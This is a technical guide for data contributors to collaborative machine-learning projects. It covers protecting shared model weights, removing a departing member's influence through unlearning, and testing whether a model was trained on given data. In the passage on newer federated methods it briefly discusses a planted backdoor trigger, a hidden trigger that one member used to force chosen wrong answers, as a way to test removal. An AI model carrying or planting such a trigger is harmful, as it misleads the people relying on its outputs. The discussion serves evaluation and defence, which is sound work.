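C could instead require the training program to encrypt the weights so that only an approved program, which answers queries in an enclave, can use them. Eichner and colleagues' design supports this because each program can encrypt its output for the next one. A could then use the model without being able to copy or retrain it. A could still distil the model from its answers, so the query program would also have to limit the number of questions.

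This arrangement is less convenient for A because the policy fixes the permitted programs when C uploads its data. A can't correct a fault with a new training program unless the policy already allows that program or C uploads the data again. The members could approve both the main program and a maintenance program at the start.

C's technical reviewer should also check that the program itself fixes the model's task, rather than leaving it to a setting. Google's programs can load extra information while they run, and that information doesn't have to be public. If A can choose the task through a setting, A could switch from tumours to insurance without changing the program's fingerprint.

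A may not want to show C its program, because the code could contain trade secrets. *Confidential Attestation* (2020) proposes checking the program against the data owner's rules inside the enclave, without revealing the code to the owner.

The hardware is another weak point. Researchers have published weaknesses in enclaves, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current ones have security limitations. Eichner and colleagues say their first version doesn't address physical attacks, processor flaws or leaks through signals such as timing. Whoever physically controls the machines has the most opportunity to exploit such weaknesses, so C should prefer a data centre that A doesn't control. The members can also set the key service to reject processors with outdated security software.

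### Keeping the model encrypted under a split key

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and get an encrypted result. In the multiparty version, each member holds a share of the key, and decryption requires a minimum number of members. If all five members must take part, C can stop the model by refusing, but one broken server can also shut it down. C can't block the model alone if any four members are enough.

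*HE-OFT* (Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü, 2026) uses this method to build a shared model that no member can read. Each member privately trains a copy of the same public model. The member then encrypts the change in the final layer, which turns the model's features into an answer, and sends the encrypted change to a server. The server combines the members' changes without decrypting them.

To ask a question, a member computes the features of its own scan or text, encrypts them and sends them to the server. The server computes the most likely answer while the data stays encrypted. The other members then help convert the result so that only the member that asked can read it.

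In the main tests, with ten members, four text tasks and one image task, the system answered 61% to 79% of questions correctly, compared with 20% to 48% for a member training alone. Training on pooled data reached 89% to 99%, but encryption itself did not reduce accuracy. On four of the five tasks, dividing the data among the members reduced accuracy more than keeping the model secret did.

The main drawback is speed. The table's figures for POSEIDON, an earlier system that trains small networks entirely under encryption, come from Kanpak and colleagues' comparison. All rows are for ten members.

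| System | Time per query | What the user receives |
|---|---|---|
| HE-OFT, 4 possible answers, one processor core | 443 seconds | The answer only |
| HE-OFT, 100 possible answers, one processor core | 1,713 seconds | The answer only |
| HE-OFT, 4 to 100 possible answers, with a graphics processor (projected) | 56 to 255 seconds | The answer only |
| HE-OFT, 4 possible answers, one processor core | 2.6 seconds | A score for every possible answer |
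| POSEIDON | 0.38 seconds | A score for every possible answer |

Returning scores is much faster than returning only answers, but it makes the model easier to copy. In HE-OFT, 769 sets of scores are enough to reconstruct the final layer. Making a copy that agrees with the original 90% of the time takes 16 to 260 times as many queries when the model returns only answers. A seven-minute wait might be acceptable for a second opinion on a hospital scan, but it is too long for a bank approving a card payment.

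A should not run the server, because the security proof assumes that the server follows the rules. A dishonest server could submit part of the secret layer for decryption as if it were an ordinary answer, and the members couldn't tell the difference. The tested version also adds less protective noise than the proof requires. Kanpak and colleagues recommend more noise and a check that blocks repeated queries, but their recommended setting still doesn't meet the formal requirement.

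Contributors should also ask when the encryption ends, because after that it no longer prevents secondary training uses. *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2026), for example, describes a system in which the model stays encrypted throughout training but is assumed to be readable once people start using it.

### Dividing the weights among members

Members can also divide the model's weights among several computers. *Federated Inference* (2026) does this with secret sharing, which splits each weight into random-looking numbers that add up to the original. A weight of 0.32 could become 0.85, −1.10 and 0.57 on three separate computers, none of which has the original weight. The computers answer queries together without reassembling the model.

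*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) divides a large language model into sections, each run by a different participant, and regularly changes the weights where the sections meet. The changes cancel out when the current sections run together, but a section saved before a change no longer works with the current ones. In tests on language models with billions of weights, up to 10,000 changes did not affect performance, and the extra communication and memory were negligible.

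The current sections must still fit together for the model to work, so anyone who collected all of them at the same moment could have a complete model. C is therefore better protected if it runs a section on its own machines than if A hosts every section under different names.

### Weights that resist new training

Some researchers have tried to make readable weights hard to adapt to forbidden tasks. The basic method, non-transferable learning, trains the model to do well on the agreed task and badly on the forbidden one:

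training loss = loss on the agreed task − λ × loss on the forbidden task

The number λ sets how strongly training pushes the model to fail at the forbidden task. With λ = 0.5, raising the loss on that task by 0.2 counts as much as lowering the loss on the agreed task by 0.1.

*SOPHON* (2024) pointed out that this protection fails if someone trains the weights further on the forbidden task, and proposed models that would still perform badly on it after such training. *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* (Hong, Xiang and Liu, 2025) tested SOPHON and four other methods against 15 attacks. None of the methods fully withstood further training on the forbidden task.

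Even permitted training can remove the protection. Hong and colleagues describe earlier research in which an attacker defeated it using less than 10% of the data for the original, permitted task. A could therefore undo the protection by accident while updating a tumour detector for new scanners.

Leaving material out of the training data has worked better. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) appeared to resist a greater amount of hostile retraining than earlier studies had tried. A project could exclude records needed only for a forbidden use. But filtering doesn't help if the same scans are useful for both diagnosis and insurance.

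It also doesn't guarantee that the model will be slow to learn the missing skill. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) built a model that contained none of the targeted information by two standard measures, yet recovered the ability in a single training step.

If A runs the training, it can also save an ordinary version of the model before adding any resistance. For C, resistant weights can at best slow down outsiders who receive the file, and they don't replace limits on who receives it.

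## Removing a departing member's influence from the model

Suppose C leaves the five-member project after training. C's 150,000 scans have influenced every weight in the tumour detector, and it has no removable module that A could delete to undo that influence. Under the sample exit clause, A must eventually retire the model or remove C's influence by an agreed method, so the members need to know what each method requires and how much of the influence it removes.

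The agreement should also define what A has to remove. The survey *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (2026) distinguishes client unlearning, which removes everything one member contributed, from sample unlearning, which removes particular records, and class unlearning, which removes a whole category. C's departure calls for client unlearning, while an objection from one of C's patients calls for sample unlearning.

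### Retraining without C

The surest method is to train a new model on the 850,000 records of A, B, D and E. This is exact unlearning, because C's data plays no part in the new weights. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) confirmed in a controlled experiment that training time grows in proportion to the number of records, so the new run should take about 85% as long as the original. That may be a few hours for a small detector, but retraining would be a serious expense for a project as large as MELLODDY.

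In a pooled project, A can retrain alone, but in federated learning B, D and E have to run the training again on their own machines. If B has since deleted its scans, the new model lacks B's contribution as well as C's.

Saved versions of the model can shorten retraining. If C joined in round 61 of 100, A can go back to the weights from the end of round 60 and redo the last 40 rounds without C. This takes 40% as many rounds as full retraining and removes C's influence just as thoroughly.

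A can also accidentally bring back some of C's influence after starting over, by using the old model to label new scans and then training the new model on those labels. The agreement should therefore forbid A from training the new model on any of the old model's outputs, including synthetic data.

Bourtoule and colleagues argue that removal is still necessary when a model is trained with differential privacy, because every record still has some influence on the model. If none had any, the model could not learn.

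### Sharded training

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, which reduces the computation needed for exact removal. A divides the records into groups, called shards, and trains a sub-model on each, without exchanging weights between sub-models. A combines the sub-models' answers to a question by vote. To remove a record, A retrains only the sub-model whose shard contained it.

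Suppose A divides the million records into 20 shards of 50,000. If it mixes all the members' records at random, the expected number of records it must retrain on after removing a batch is

records to retrain on = N × (1 − (1 − 1/S)ᴷ) − K

where N is the total number of records, S the number of shards and K the number of records to remove. For one patient, the result is 49,999. For C's 150,000 records, the term (1 − 1/20) raised to the power of 150,000 is practically zero, which leaves 1,000,000 − 150,000 = 850,000. Each shard contains about 7,500 of C's records, so A has to retrain all 20 sub-models on the 42,500 records left in each. That is as much work as full retraining.

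The result is very different if each shard holds only one member's records. A's records fill eight shards, B's six, C's three, D's two and E's one. When C leaves, A deletes three sub-models and the other 17 continue to vote.

| Records to remove | How A arranged the shards | Sub-models affected | Records to retrain on |
|---|---|---|---|
| One patient's record | Either way | 1 | 49,999 |
| 60 patients' records | Mixed at random | About 19 | About 954,000 |
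| All of C's records | Mixed at random | 20 | 850,000 |
| All of C's records | By member | 3, which A deletes | 0 |

The benefit disappears quickly. In the second row, sixty withdrawals out of a million records are enough to affect nearly every shard if they arrive together. Bourtoule and colleagues found that their method saved time only while the number of requests was less than about three times the number of shards.

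A can save more time by adding each shard's data in slices and saving the weights before each new slice. If C's records come last, A can return to the weights saved just before they were added. But only one member's records can come last. If D's records come just before C's, removing D means going back to earlier weights and then training on C's records again.

Sharding can make the model much less accurate, because each sub-model learns from a fraction of the data. On simple tasks, Bourtoule and colleagues found that using 20 shards lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, a single model had the right answer among its five best guesses 92.87% of the time. Sharding lowered this by about 16 points on average. Averaging the sub-models' probabilities instead of counting votes reduced the drop to about 12 points. Starting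 from a model already trained on public images helped far more. In a test with ten shards and 100 categories, accuracy fell by about four points for the best guess and less than one point for the best five.

These tests mixed the data at random. Shards that follow member boundaries may do worse, because each sub-model is trained on only one hospital's patients and scanners. Voting is also a problem if C is the only member with cases of a rare disease. C's three sub-models may recognise the disease, but the other 17, trained without any cases of it, can outvote them. The members could then remove C's data easily, but would benefit little from it while C was still a member.

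### Rebuilding a federated model from past updates

Federated averaging combines all the members' updates in every round, so there is no sub-model to delete. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Federated Unlearning*, introduced the first method designed to remove a member from such a model faster than by retraining. Their method, FedEraser, uses a record of the earlier training:

1. During training, the orchestrator stores the members' updates at intervals, such as every second round.
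2. After C leaves, the orchestrator returns to the initial weights, which C never influenced, and applies the first stored updates from A, B, D and E.
3. For each later stored round, these four members train briefly, starting from the rebuilt model. Their new updates show the direction in which the weights should now move.
4. The orchestrator stretches or shrinks each new update to the length of the stored one, averages the results and applies them.

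Suppose B's stored update changed two weights by 0.3 and 0.4. Its length is the square root of 0.3² + 0.4², which is 0.5. B's short new training run changes the same weights by 0.08 and 0.06, a length of 0.1. The orchestrator multiplies the new update by five and changes the weights by 0.40 and 0.30. It keeps the old update's length but not its direction, because B computed the old update from a model that already contained C's influence.

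FedEraser halves the work by using every second training round, and halves it again by halving the members' local training. It was therefore about four times faster than retraining in tests with 20 members and small models. Its accuracy was 0.61 percentage points lower on average. Storing only every tenth round increased the speedup to about 12 times, but Liu and colleagues suspected that more of the departing member's influence remained.

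FedEraser has done much worse in some later tests. *Not All Retained Clients Are Equal* (Nguyen and Pham, 2026) tested it with images distributed very unevenly among 64 members. On a task with ten categories, the rebuilt model was right 9.68% of the time, no better than guessing, while a retrained model reached 55.28%. In a different test of the same task, with ten members and less uneven data, FedEraser reached 69.52%, close to the result of retraining. C should therefore ask for a trial on the project's own data before accepting a method based on published figures.

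### Newer federated methods

In several newer methods, the departing member helps undo its own training. *Federated Unlearning* (2022), a later paper with the same main title, describes an early example. The departing member adjusts the model to do worse on that member's records, while keeping it within a set distance of a reference model based on the other members' weights. The other members then repair the damage in a few ordinary training rounds.

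*Causal Unlearning in Collaborative Optimization* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that skips the repair rounds. C estimates how far its data moved the weights, accounting for how sharply the loss curves around the finished model, and sends the server a correction. The server needs no stored updates. The estimate assumes that the removed data is a small part of the whole. The main tests removed about 10%, and C's 15% share fits that assumption less well.

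*HermesHFL* (Sun, Liwang and colleagues, 2026) adapted the idea to GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights. The members freeze the original weights and train only a small add-on. When C leaves, it trains the add-on in reverse, and the system removes any part of C's correction that would interfere with the others' learning. For example, if the others' updates point in the direction (1, 0) and C's correction is (3, 4), the system changes the 3 to zero, then scales the result back to the original length of 5, which gives (0, 5).

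Nguyen and Pham instead choose which of the remaining members should repair the model. The server favours members whose earlier updates agreed with the overall model but differed from C's, then runs 20 more rounds with 25 of the 63 remaining members. In a project with only four members left, choosing among them would save little and could lose knowledge that only one of them has.

| Method | Test | Saving compared with retraining | Accuracy compared with retraining |
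|---|---|---|---|
| FedEraser (2020) | 20 members, small models | About 4 times faster | 0.61 points lower on average |
| Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) | 10 members, images | 47.75 times faster | Within 0.6 points |
| Sun and colleagues (2026) | 10 or 20 members, GPT-2 | 2.5 to 3.3 times faster per round | From 1.2 points lower to 0.3 higher |
| Nguyen and Pham (2026), version that favours accuracy | 64 members, images | 57% to 61% less computing, including the original training | From 6.0 points lower to 1.8 higher |

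*Dual-Phase Federated Deep Unlearning via Weight-Aware Rollback and Reconstruction* (2025) describes another method, which rolls back the weights that the departing member changed most, then uses a second neural network to find and remove smaller contributions. The method was 12 times more efficient than retraining.

Speed and accuracy don't measure how much of C's influence is gone. Mahdavi and colleagues also tested their method on a backdoor, a hidden trigger that one member had planted to make the model give a chosen wrong answer. The trigger worked 84% of the time before removal and 71% afterwards, compared with 10% after retraining. But in the main test, membership inference found no more trace of the departing member than in a retrained model. A model can therefore pass one test of removal and still keep much of a member's influence.

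Sun and colleagues had more success with a backdoor, whose success rate fell from above 90% to almost zero. Their own rule for accepting a removal is weaker because it requires only that the model's predictions on the departing member's data change by a set amount. A badly damaged model would also meet this requirement.

Nguyen and Pham's results are hard to apply to an honest hospital. In their tests, the departing member had deliberately mislabelled its data, so even a retrained model matched its labels no more than 7% of the time. After C leaves, a retrained tumour detector should still be right about most of C's scans, because it has learned from similar patients elsewhere. A very low score on C's scans would suggest that the model had been damaged rather than that C's influence had been successfully removed.

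The time saved may also be modest. In one test, Sun and colleagues' method took 29 minutes for the whole run, while retraining took 78. For a model of that size, C can reasonably insist on retraining. Approximate methods are easier to justify when retraining would take weeks or when some members can no longer take part.

In a split model, C can withdraw its own layers, but A's layers have also learned from C. *Split Federated Unlearning* (2026) considers updating only the members' side, only the server's side, or both, and notes that any part left frozen is unchanged by the removal. C's influence therefore remains in A's layers if A leaves them frozen.

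### What the orchestrator has to keep

Most of these methods work only if the orchestrator prepared for them before the first round. Depending on the method in the agreement, it needs:

- the initial weights and the training settings
- the weights saved just before each member's first update
- a record of who took part in each round
- for FedEraser, the members' updates from regular intervals
- for Nguyen and Pham's method, a running summary of each member's updates to the final layer.

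A group can usually store each member's updates separately. For a model with a billion weights at two bytes each, an update takes up 2 GB, so keeping five members' updates from 50 rounds would take 500 GB, which fits on an ordinary disk. The greater concern is the members' privacy if someone steals the 250 updates.

Storing members' updates also conflicts with secure aggregation, which hides them from the orchestrator. FedEraser may be able to work around this. It never uses C's old updates, so the orchestrator can delete them. For the remaining members, its formula uses the full stored update only for the first round and just the update's length for each later round. In principle, these members could keep their own first updates and record the lengths of the later ones. The orchestrator would still see their new updates during the rebuilding, unless the members changed the method further.

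The sample retention clause requires A to delete the updates, so it would rule out FedEraser in its published form. It would not interfere with retraining from a saved version or with Mahdavi and colleagues' method.

### Approximate unlearning in large language models

Retraining a large language model can cost too much to justify for one departure, so A would more likely adjust the finished model. The simplest approach is to train the model to raise its loss on C's documents instead of lowering it. A would usually combine this with ordinary training on material the model should remember. Other methods, such as NPO and SimNPO, treat the model's answers about C's material as examples to avoid.

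Reversal without such safeguards can ruin a model. When Mahdavi and colleagues tried it on their image classifier, accuracy fell to 10%, the same as guessing at random among ten categories.

TOFU, a common test for language models, consists of questions about invented authors. The model learns the authors' biographies, then has to forget some of them and remember the rest. In *Does Unlearning Survive Collaboration?*, Liu, Teng and colleagues (2026) used TOFU to compare methods on a Llama model with 8 billion weights. After unlearning with SimNPO, the model's answers still contained 16.2% of the wording of the correct answers it should have forgotten. This is low, but it measures only what the model reveals when asked directly.

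### How removed knowledge comes back

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger tested whether unlearning removes facts from a model's weights or only hides them. They trained unlearned models on some of the facts the models were supposed to have forgotten, then tested them on the others. The models recovered 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning. If the facts had been removed from the weights, training on some of them should not have restored accuracy on the others.

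Compression can also undo unlearning. Companies often round a model's weights to fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.32 to 0.34. If A then rounds every weight to one decimal place, both values become 0.3 and the change disappears. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that, after unlearning with methods designed to preserve their other abilities, models retained on average 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after rounding to four bits per weight.

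A could unintentionally restore part of what C paid to have removed, either through Maintenance Training, which the sample contract lets A carry out without asking, or by compressing the model to fit it into a scanner. A should repeat the removal tests after each such change, on the version it uses. Newer methods resist further training better, but the one-step recovery in Rosati and colleagues' experiment is a reason not to rely on resistance alone.

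### When several copies work together

Many AI systems now send the same question to several copies of a model and combine their answers. Liu, Teng and colleagues tested whether unlearning still works in this setup. Three copies of the unlearned model each wrote a response, and a fourth combined them. With the unlearning method SimNPO, the share of forgotten wording rose from 16.2% in a direct answer to 28.6% in the combined answer. The combined answer revealed more than a direct answer with all the existing methods they tested.

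This happens partly because separate clues can add up. In one example, the model refused to give an email address when asked directly, but the team's messages contained clues to the address's format, the person's identity and the domain, which together were enough to reconstruct it. A drug company's confidential result could leak the same way if one copy of the model described the molecule, another the test and a third the range of the result.

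The researchers then trained the model against this kind of leak. A separate model read the team's messages and tried to reconstruct the forgotten facts, and training discouraged messages that helped it succeed. The share of forgotten wording in the team's final answer fell to 12.5%, and the model remembered slightly more of the other biographies than it did with SimNPO. Simply reversing the training left 18.2%, did much more damage to what the model should have remembered, and made it refuse 22% of harmless questions.

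Even with the new method, a reader with access to all the team's messages recovered 19.3% of the forgotten wording, or 25% when seven copies contributed instead of three. When the model was trained only to keep its answers clean, the reader recovered 41.8% and 49.4%, respectively. If A runs the model in teams, C should therefore ask for tests of both the final answers and the intermediate messages, which A may store in logs. Liu, Teng and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show that the material was deleted from the weights. The best current methods for large language models can make C's material much harder to obtain, but C should not accept them as equivalent to retraining.

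### Removing data and blocking outputs

Even retraining may not give a contributor what it expects. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between removing the effect of data on the weights and suppressing certain content in the model's outputs. A developer could delete every copyrighted picture of Spiderman and retrain, yet the new model might still draw something very like Spiderman, because it can generalise from other pictures. A filter could block such drawings without changing the weights. The paper therefore puts "gold standard" in quotation marks when it applies the term to retraining.

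The same could happen in the five-member project. Suppose C is a drug company that contributed unpublished toxicity measurements. A model retrained without them may still predict many of the values correctly from the other companies' data, so removing C's records may not restore its commercial advantage.

This objection has a good answer in C's case, because C is entitled only to withdraw its own contribution, and retraining does exactly that. C is not entitled to stop the others from learning similar things from their own data. The objection is also weaker for a tumour detector than for a model that writes text or draws pictures, because the detector can only choose among fixed answers. Bogen and colleagues themselves note that researchers developed nearly all the approximate methods with mathematical guarantees for models of this simpler kind.

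Blocking outputs is still useful in some cases. If a language model repeats passages from C's reports, A can install a filter the same day and remove the data later. But the filter protects C only while A runs the model, since anyone who receives the weights can use them without it. Filters also miss some of the outputs they should block. Bogen and colleagues doubt that unlearning methods will ever deliver full legal compliance, and they recommend that policymakers consider what counts as reasonable best efforts. Members can be more specific in a contract by promising removal and blocking separately, with a method and a deadline for each.

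### The cost to the other members

B, D and E may lose accuracy because of a decision they had no part in. How much they lose depends more on how unusual C's data is than on the number of records. In one round of Sun and colleagues' tests, the system happened to select four members for whom sports articles made up only 2.5% of their data, compared with 25% of the test questions. The model got worse at recognising sports news, then recovered in the next round when other members took part. If C is the only hospital with cases of a rare cancer, no later round can repair the loss. The members should test the new detector separately on each disease before they replace the old one, since a good overall score could hide the failure.

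Sun and colleagues also designed a payment system for members that join and leave, using a group of banks as one example. Each member's contract sets a payment for taking part and a penalty for withdrawing a contribution. The penalties go towards recruiting members for later rounds. A member that has left can rejoin once the system accepts the removal. Its reputation score is the weighted share of recent rounds in which it asked for removal, so frequent withdrawals make the score worse.

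If the score covers three rounds and each round counts half as much as the one after it, the weights are 4, 2 and 1, starting with the latest. A member that withdrew in the latest round scores 4/7, or 0.57. If it makes no further requests, its score falls to 2/7 and then 1/7. The system treats the score as the probability of another request and takes it into account when setting the terms. In simulations with 20 members, total benefits were 14.7% higher than with retraining and 37.1% higher than when members that left could never return. These benefits come from a formula, not from real banks, so they are of little use for deciding how large a fee should be.

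An exit fee is fair if C leaves because it changed its mind, since the other members have to pay for computing and testing. It would be unfair if C left because A broke the agreement. The members also shouldn't pass the fee on to patients who exercise their data protection rights, because the GDPR generally lets patients do so for free.

Fixed removal dates can reduce the retraining needed when members leave at different times. If C leaves in March and D in May, retraining after each departure would use 850,000 and then 750,000 records, or 1.6 million in total, while a single run in June would use 750,000. The single run would also have the privacy benefit that MELLODDY's researchers saw in group departures. C and D would have to accept continued use of the old model until June, preferably with a ban on any new training.

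Some requests may be in bad faith. C could threaten to leave just before A launches a product, hoping for a payment, or demand removal to weaken a competitor. A notice period and a temporary right to keep using the old model remove much of this leverage without requiring C to justify its decision.

In the methods where C computes the correction, C could send one that damages the model, either deliberately or by mistake. Mahdavi and colleagues limit the size of the correction, and the method from 2022 keeps the corrected model close to the other members' models. The orchestrator should also test the corrected model on the remaining members' data and keep the old version until the new one passes. If the members no longer trust C, they can retrain or use FedEraser, neither of which needs anything from C.

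### Copies outside the owner's control

Unlearning changes only the file someone applies it to. If B has a copy of the old weights, that copy still contains C's influence until B replaces it. The same is true of A's backups and of models that A derived before the removal. A has to remove C's influence from each derived model separately or rebuild that model from the cleaned weights.

C's influence is harder to remove from distilled models, because retraining the detector doesn't change them and A may not know that a customer has made one. The customer would have to collect new answers from the retrained detector and train again. C can require this only if the customer has agreed to it.

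Before the removal starts, A should give C a list of every known copy, derived model and distilled model, and state whether the holder of each will replace, delete or keep it. If someone has already published the old weights, A can stop distributing them but can't recall downloaded copies.

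## Testing what a model was trained on, and whether data was removed

After C leaves, A reports that it has retrained the tumour detector without C's scans and that its new insurance model made no use of them. C can test both models by sending them inputs and studying the answers. C can also ask A for proof of how it trained them.

C needs to test A's other models, the retrained detector, and any similar product that another company sells. It doesn't need to test the original shared model, because nobody disputes that it learned from C's scans. A positive result for the insurance model would not show whether A trained it on scans that A should have deleted or started from the shared weights. The sample contract covers both cases, but C should word its accusation to fit either.

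### How a membership test works

Membership inference tests whether a model learned from a particular record. Models tend to have a lower loss on records from their training data. A low loss alone proves little, though, because any model finds a short report full of standard phrases easy to predict. Stronger tests ask how much better the observed loss fits one explanation than the other:

likelihood ratio = P(observed loss | trained with the record) / P(observed loss | trained without it)

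P is the probability of what comes before the bar, given what comes after it. To estimate the ratio, a tester could train 100 reference models that include one of C's reports and 100 that leave it out. If 30 of the models trained with the report have about the same loss on that report as A's model, and 5 of the models trained without it do, the ratio is 0.30 / 0.05 = 6. The tester concludes that A used the report if the ratio is above a chosen threshold.

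The false positive rate is the share of unused records that the test wrongly flags. Even when this rate is low, most accusations can be false if A used few of the records C tests. Suppose a test wrongly flags 1% of unused records and correctly flags 3.8% of used ones. If C runs it on 100,000 records and A used 200 of them, the test flags about 8 used records and 998 unused ones, so more than 99% of the accusations are false. If A had used half of the records, 79% of the accusations would be correct.

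Differential privacy makes these tests less powerful. With ε = 0.1, a test that wrongly flags 1% of unused records can correctly flag at most 1.105% of used ones. A contributor that requires strong protection for each patient therefore loses most of its ability to detect misuse of a single record.

### Results on large language models

The best-known test based on the likelihood ratio, LiRA, needs many reference models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 of them to find out how well LiRA works on language models (*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, 2025). They measured the chance that the test scores a random record used in training above a random unused one, where 0.5 is guessing. For models with 10 million to 1 billion weights trained on each text once, the best result was just under 0.7, and larger models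 were not consistently easier to test. Training a small model on half as much text, but using each text twice, raised the score from 0.620 to 0.744.

Tests that don't use reference models take less compute but do worse. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared texts that a model had already been trained on with texts scheduled for later in the same shuffled training run. None of the six tests was significantly better than guessing on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights.

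*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly how training on a document once affects a model. The researchers repeated a 50-billion-token training stage of OLMo 2, an open model with 1 billion weights, and inserted one document, chosen at random, from each of 7,814 matched pairs. They then compared the result with the official model, whose training was otherwise the same, which made it a better reference model than any real accuser would have.

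Even so, their main test caught only 3.8% of the documents used once in training, at a false positive rate of 1%. An improved version caught 8.8%. Setting a separate threshold for each type of text raised this to 31.4%, mostly because short, formulaic forum posts were easy to detect. Repetition again made documents much easier to detect. The main test caught 6% of scientific papers used once in training, 41% of those used four times and 79% of those used eight times, although these figures are rough because most repetition levels had only about 100 pairs.

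After the model went through the full official process that turns it into a chat assistant, 89% of the average effect remained, so A can't count on ordinary further training to hide the use of a large collection.

*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found similar limits for models trained with standard precautions against overfitting (learning the training examples too closely). It recommends using LiRA to rank records for investigation rather than to single out a few of them. C could use such a ranking to decide which of its records an auditor should look for in A's logs.

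### Why a positive result is hard to prove

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that membership inference tests can't provide convincing evidence against large commercial models. An accuser has to show that the result would be unlikely if the developer had not used the data. The relevant false positive rate is therefore the share of models trained the same way, but without the data, that would also test positive. To measure it, the accuser would have to retrain the model repeatedly without the data, but the accuser normally doesn't know the rest of the training set or the exact training procedure, and couldn't afford the computing.

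Accusers use substitutes, but each has a flaw:

- **Newer records.** An accuser can test records from after the model's training ended, which the model can't have seen. But topics and style change over time. In one benchmark that Wang and colleagues discuss, a program that only counted words caught 94.7% of the supposed training texts at a false positive rate of 5%, without using the model at all.
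- **Records from just before and after the cutoff.** These are more alike, but the developer may have collected that kind of data much earlier and never seen either set.
- **Unpublished drafts.** A draft usually differs in quality from the final version. Publication also influences other texts. Even if J.K. Rowling had picked Harry Potter's name at random from a list, a model that had never seen the books would still prefer it to the other names, because fan sites and reviews use it.

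An accused owner can exploit such flaws in court. Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that tests often flag records that were not used in training but closely resemble ones that were. A could show a judge that the test also flags scans from a hospital that never joined the project.

The argument is weaker within a joint project. Zhang and colleagues accept membership tests when researchers know the whole training process and can repeat it. If the tumour detector takes a few hours to train, an auditor with access to the other members' data could train 100 versions without C's scans and count the false positives. C's scans are also private, so no other sites have copied from them. These advantages don't apply to an outside company with a large model and secret training data.

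Zhang and colleagues allow three exceptions: random markers, watermarked data and long passages that the model repeats word for word. For repeated passages, they estimate that the false positive rate is at most roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible answers. Suppose C tries 1,000 prompts and one makes A's language model repeat 50 distinctive words from a report. If a billion other answers were about equally plausible, the chance of a coincidence would be about one in a million. This figure is only a rough guide, because nobody can count the plausible answers exactly. The test needs only the model's answers, but it doesn't work on a tumour detector, which can't repeat passages.

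### Planting a marker

A marker gives C an error rate it can calculate exactly. The method works like this:

1. C creates 1,000 random strings in the same format, such as made-up document references.
2. C draws one at random and deposits the full list, with the winner marked, in a sealed file with a trustee.
3. C inserts the winner into some of the reports it contributes and keeps the other 999 secret.
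4. If C later suspects a model, an auditor measures the model's loss on all 1,000 strings and ranks them from lowest to highest.

If the model never learned from C's reports, it has no reason to prefer the winner. The winner is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000:

p = rank / number of strings

A p-value is the chance of a result at least this strong if the model did not use the data. It is 1/1,000 if the planted string ranks first and 3/1,000 if it ranks third. C doesn't have to know anything about A's training, because the randomness comes from C's own draw.

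Testing more models makes a false positive more likely. If C tests ten of A's models and one ranks the planted string first, C must multiply the p-value by ten, which raises it from 1/1,000 to 1%. To keep the overall error rate at 1 in 1,000, C would need a p-value of 1/10,000 for one of the models. C could draw the planted string from a list of 10,000, or plant a second marker drawn from a separate list. The chance of both markers ranking first in the same model by luck is one in a million, or one in 100,000 after correcting for ten models. C must also report how many models it tested, including those with negative results.

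Marks too weak to prove anything in a single file can add up to strong evidence across many. *RepoMark* (2025) describes a method for computer code in which the owner picks one of several ways to name the variables in each file. The tester ranks each published version among the alternatives and adds up the ranks across all files. With ten versions per file and 100 files, the expected total for a model that wasn't trained on the files is 550, and a total of 450 or less would occur by chance only about once in 4,000 tests. A hospital could try something similar with harmless choices, such as the order of headings in its reports.

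The test fails if A finds the markers and removes them. *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (2026) raises this problem for random DNA sequences. In its experiments, the markers were 64 letters long and the real training sequences were 256, so length alone would have identified the markers. A program that deletes duplicates could also remove markers by accident. In federated learning, C has an advantage because its records, including the markers, stay on its own machines.

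A marker has to be harmless too. C should keep it out of diagnoses, doses and anything else that could affect patients, and tell A in the contract that the data contains markers without revealing which ones. Disclosing this also protects C from the claim that it supplied defective data. A negative result doesn't prove that A complied, because the model may have been trained on the marker without memorizing it. Most of the evidence here comes from text, so a hospital that contributes only images should run a trial first.

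### Testing a whole collection

Dataset inference combines weak signals from many records to test whether a model was trained on a collection. In the OLMo experiment, Banaei and colleagues needed only 13 matched pairs to detect that the collection had been used 80% of the time, at a 5% error rate, with a nearly ideal reference model, and 87 pairs with an older public version of the model.

A 5% error rate means one false accusation in 20, which is too high for a serious dispute. By the same formula, a 0.1% error rate would require about 31 pairs with the ideal reference and more than 200 with the older version. A hospital could easily reserve that many reports, though these numbers come from a single model and may not apply to others.

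The comparison records must come from the same source as the records being tested. The OLMo researchers compared 13 scientific papers with forum posts, none of which the model had trained on. More than 99.9% of the time, the test wrongly indicated that the model had trained on the papers, because training on other papers had made all papers easier to predict. Similarly, C can't use another hospital's reports for comparison, because A's model may simply be better at predicting C's style of report. Adding more records doesn't correct this error.

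Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, describe a method that tests individual documents and whole collections, and lists the documents most likely to have been in the training data. For one document, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of reserved documents that score at least as high) / (number of reserved documents + 1)

The lowest possible p-value is 1/100 with 99 reserved documents and 1/1,000 with 999. Niu and colleagues tried the method on books, scientific papers, synthetic text, and medical questions and answers.

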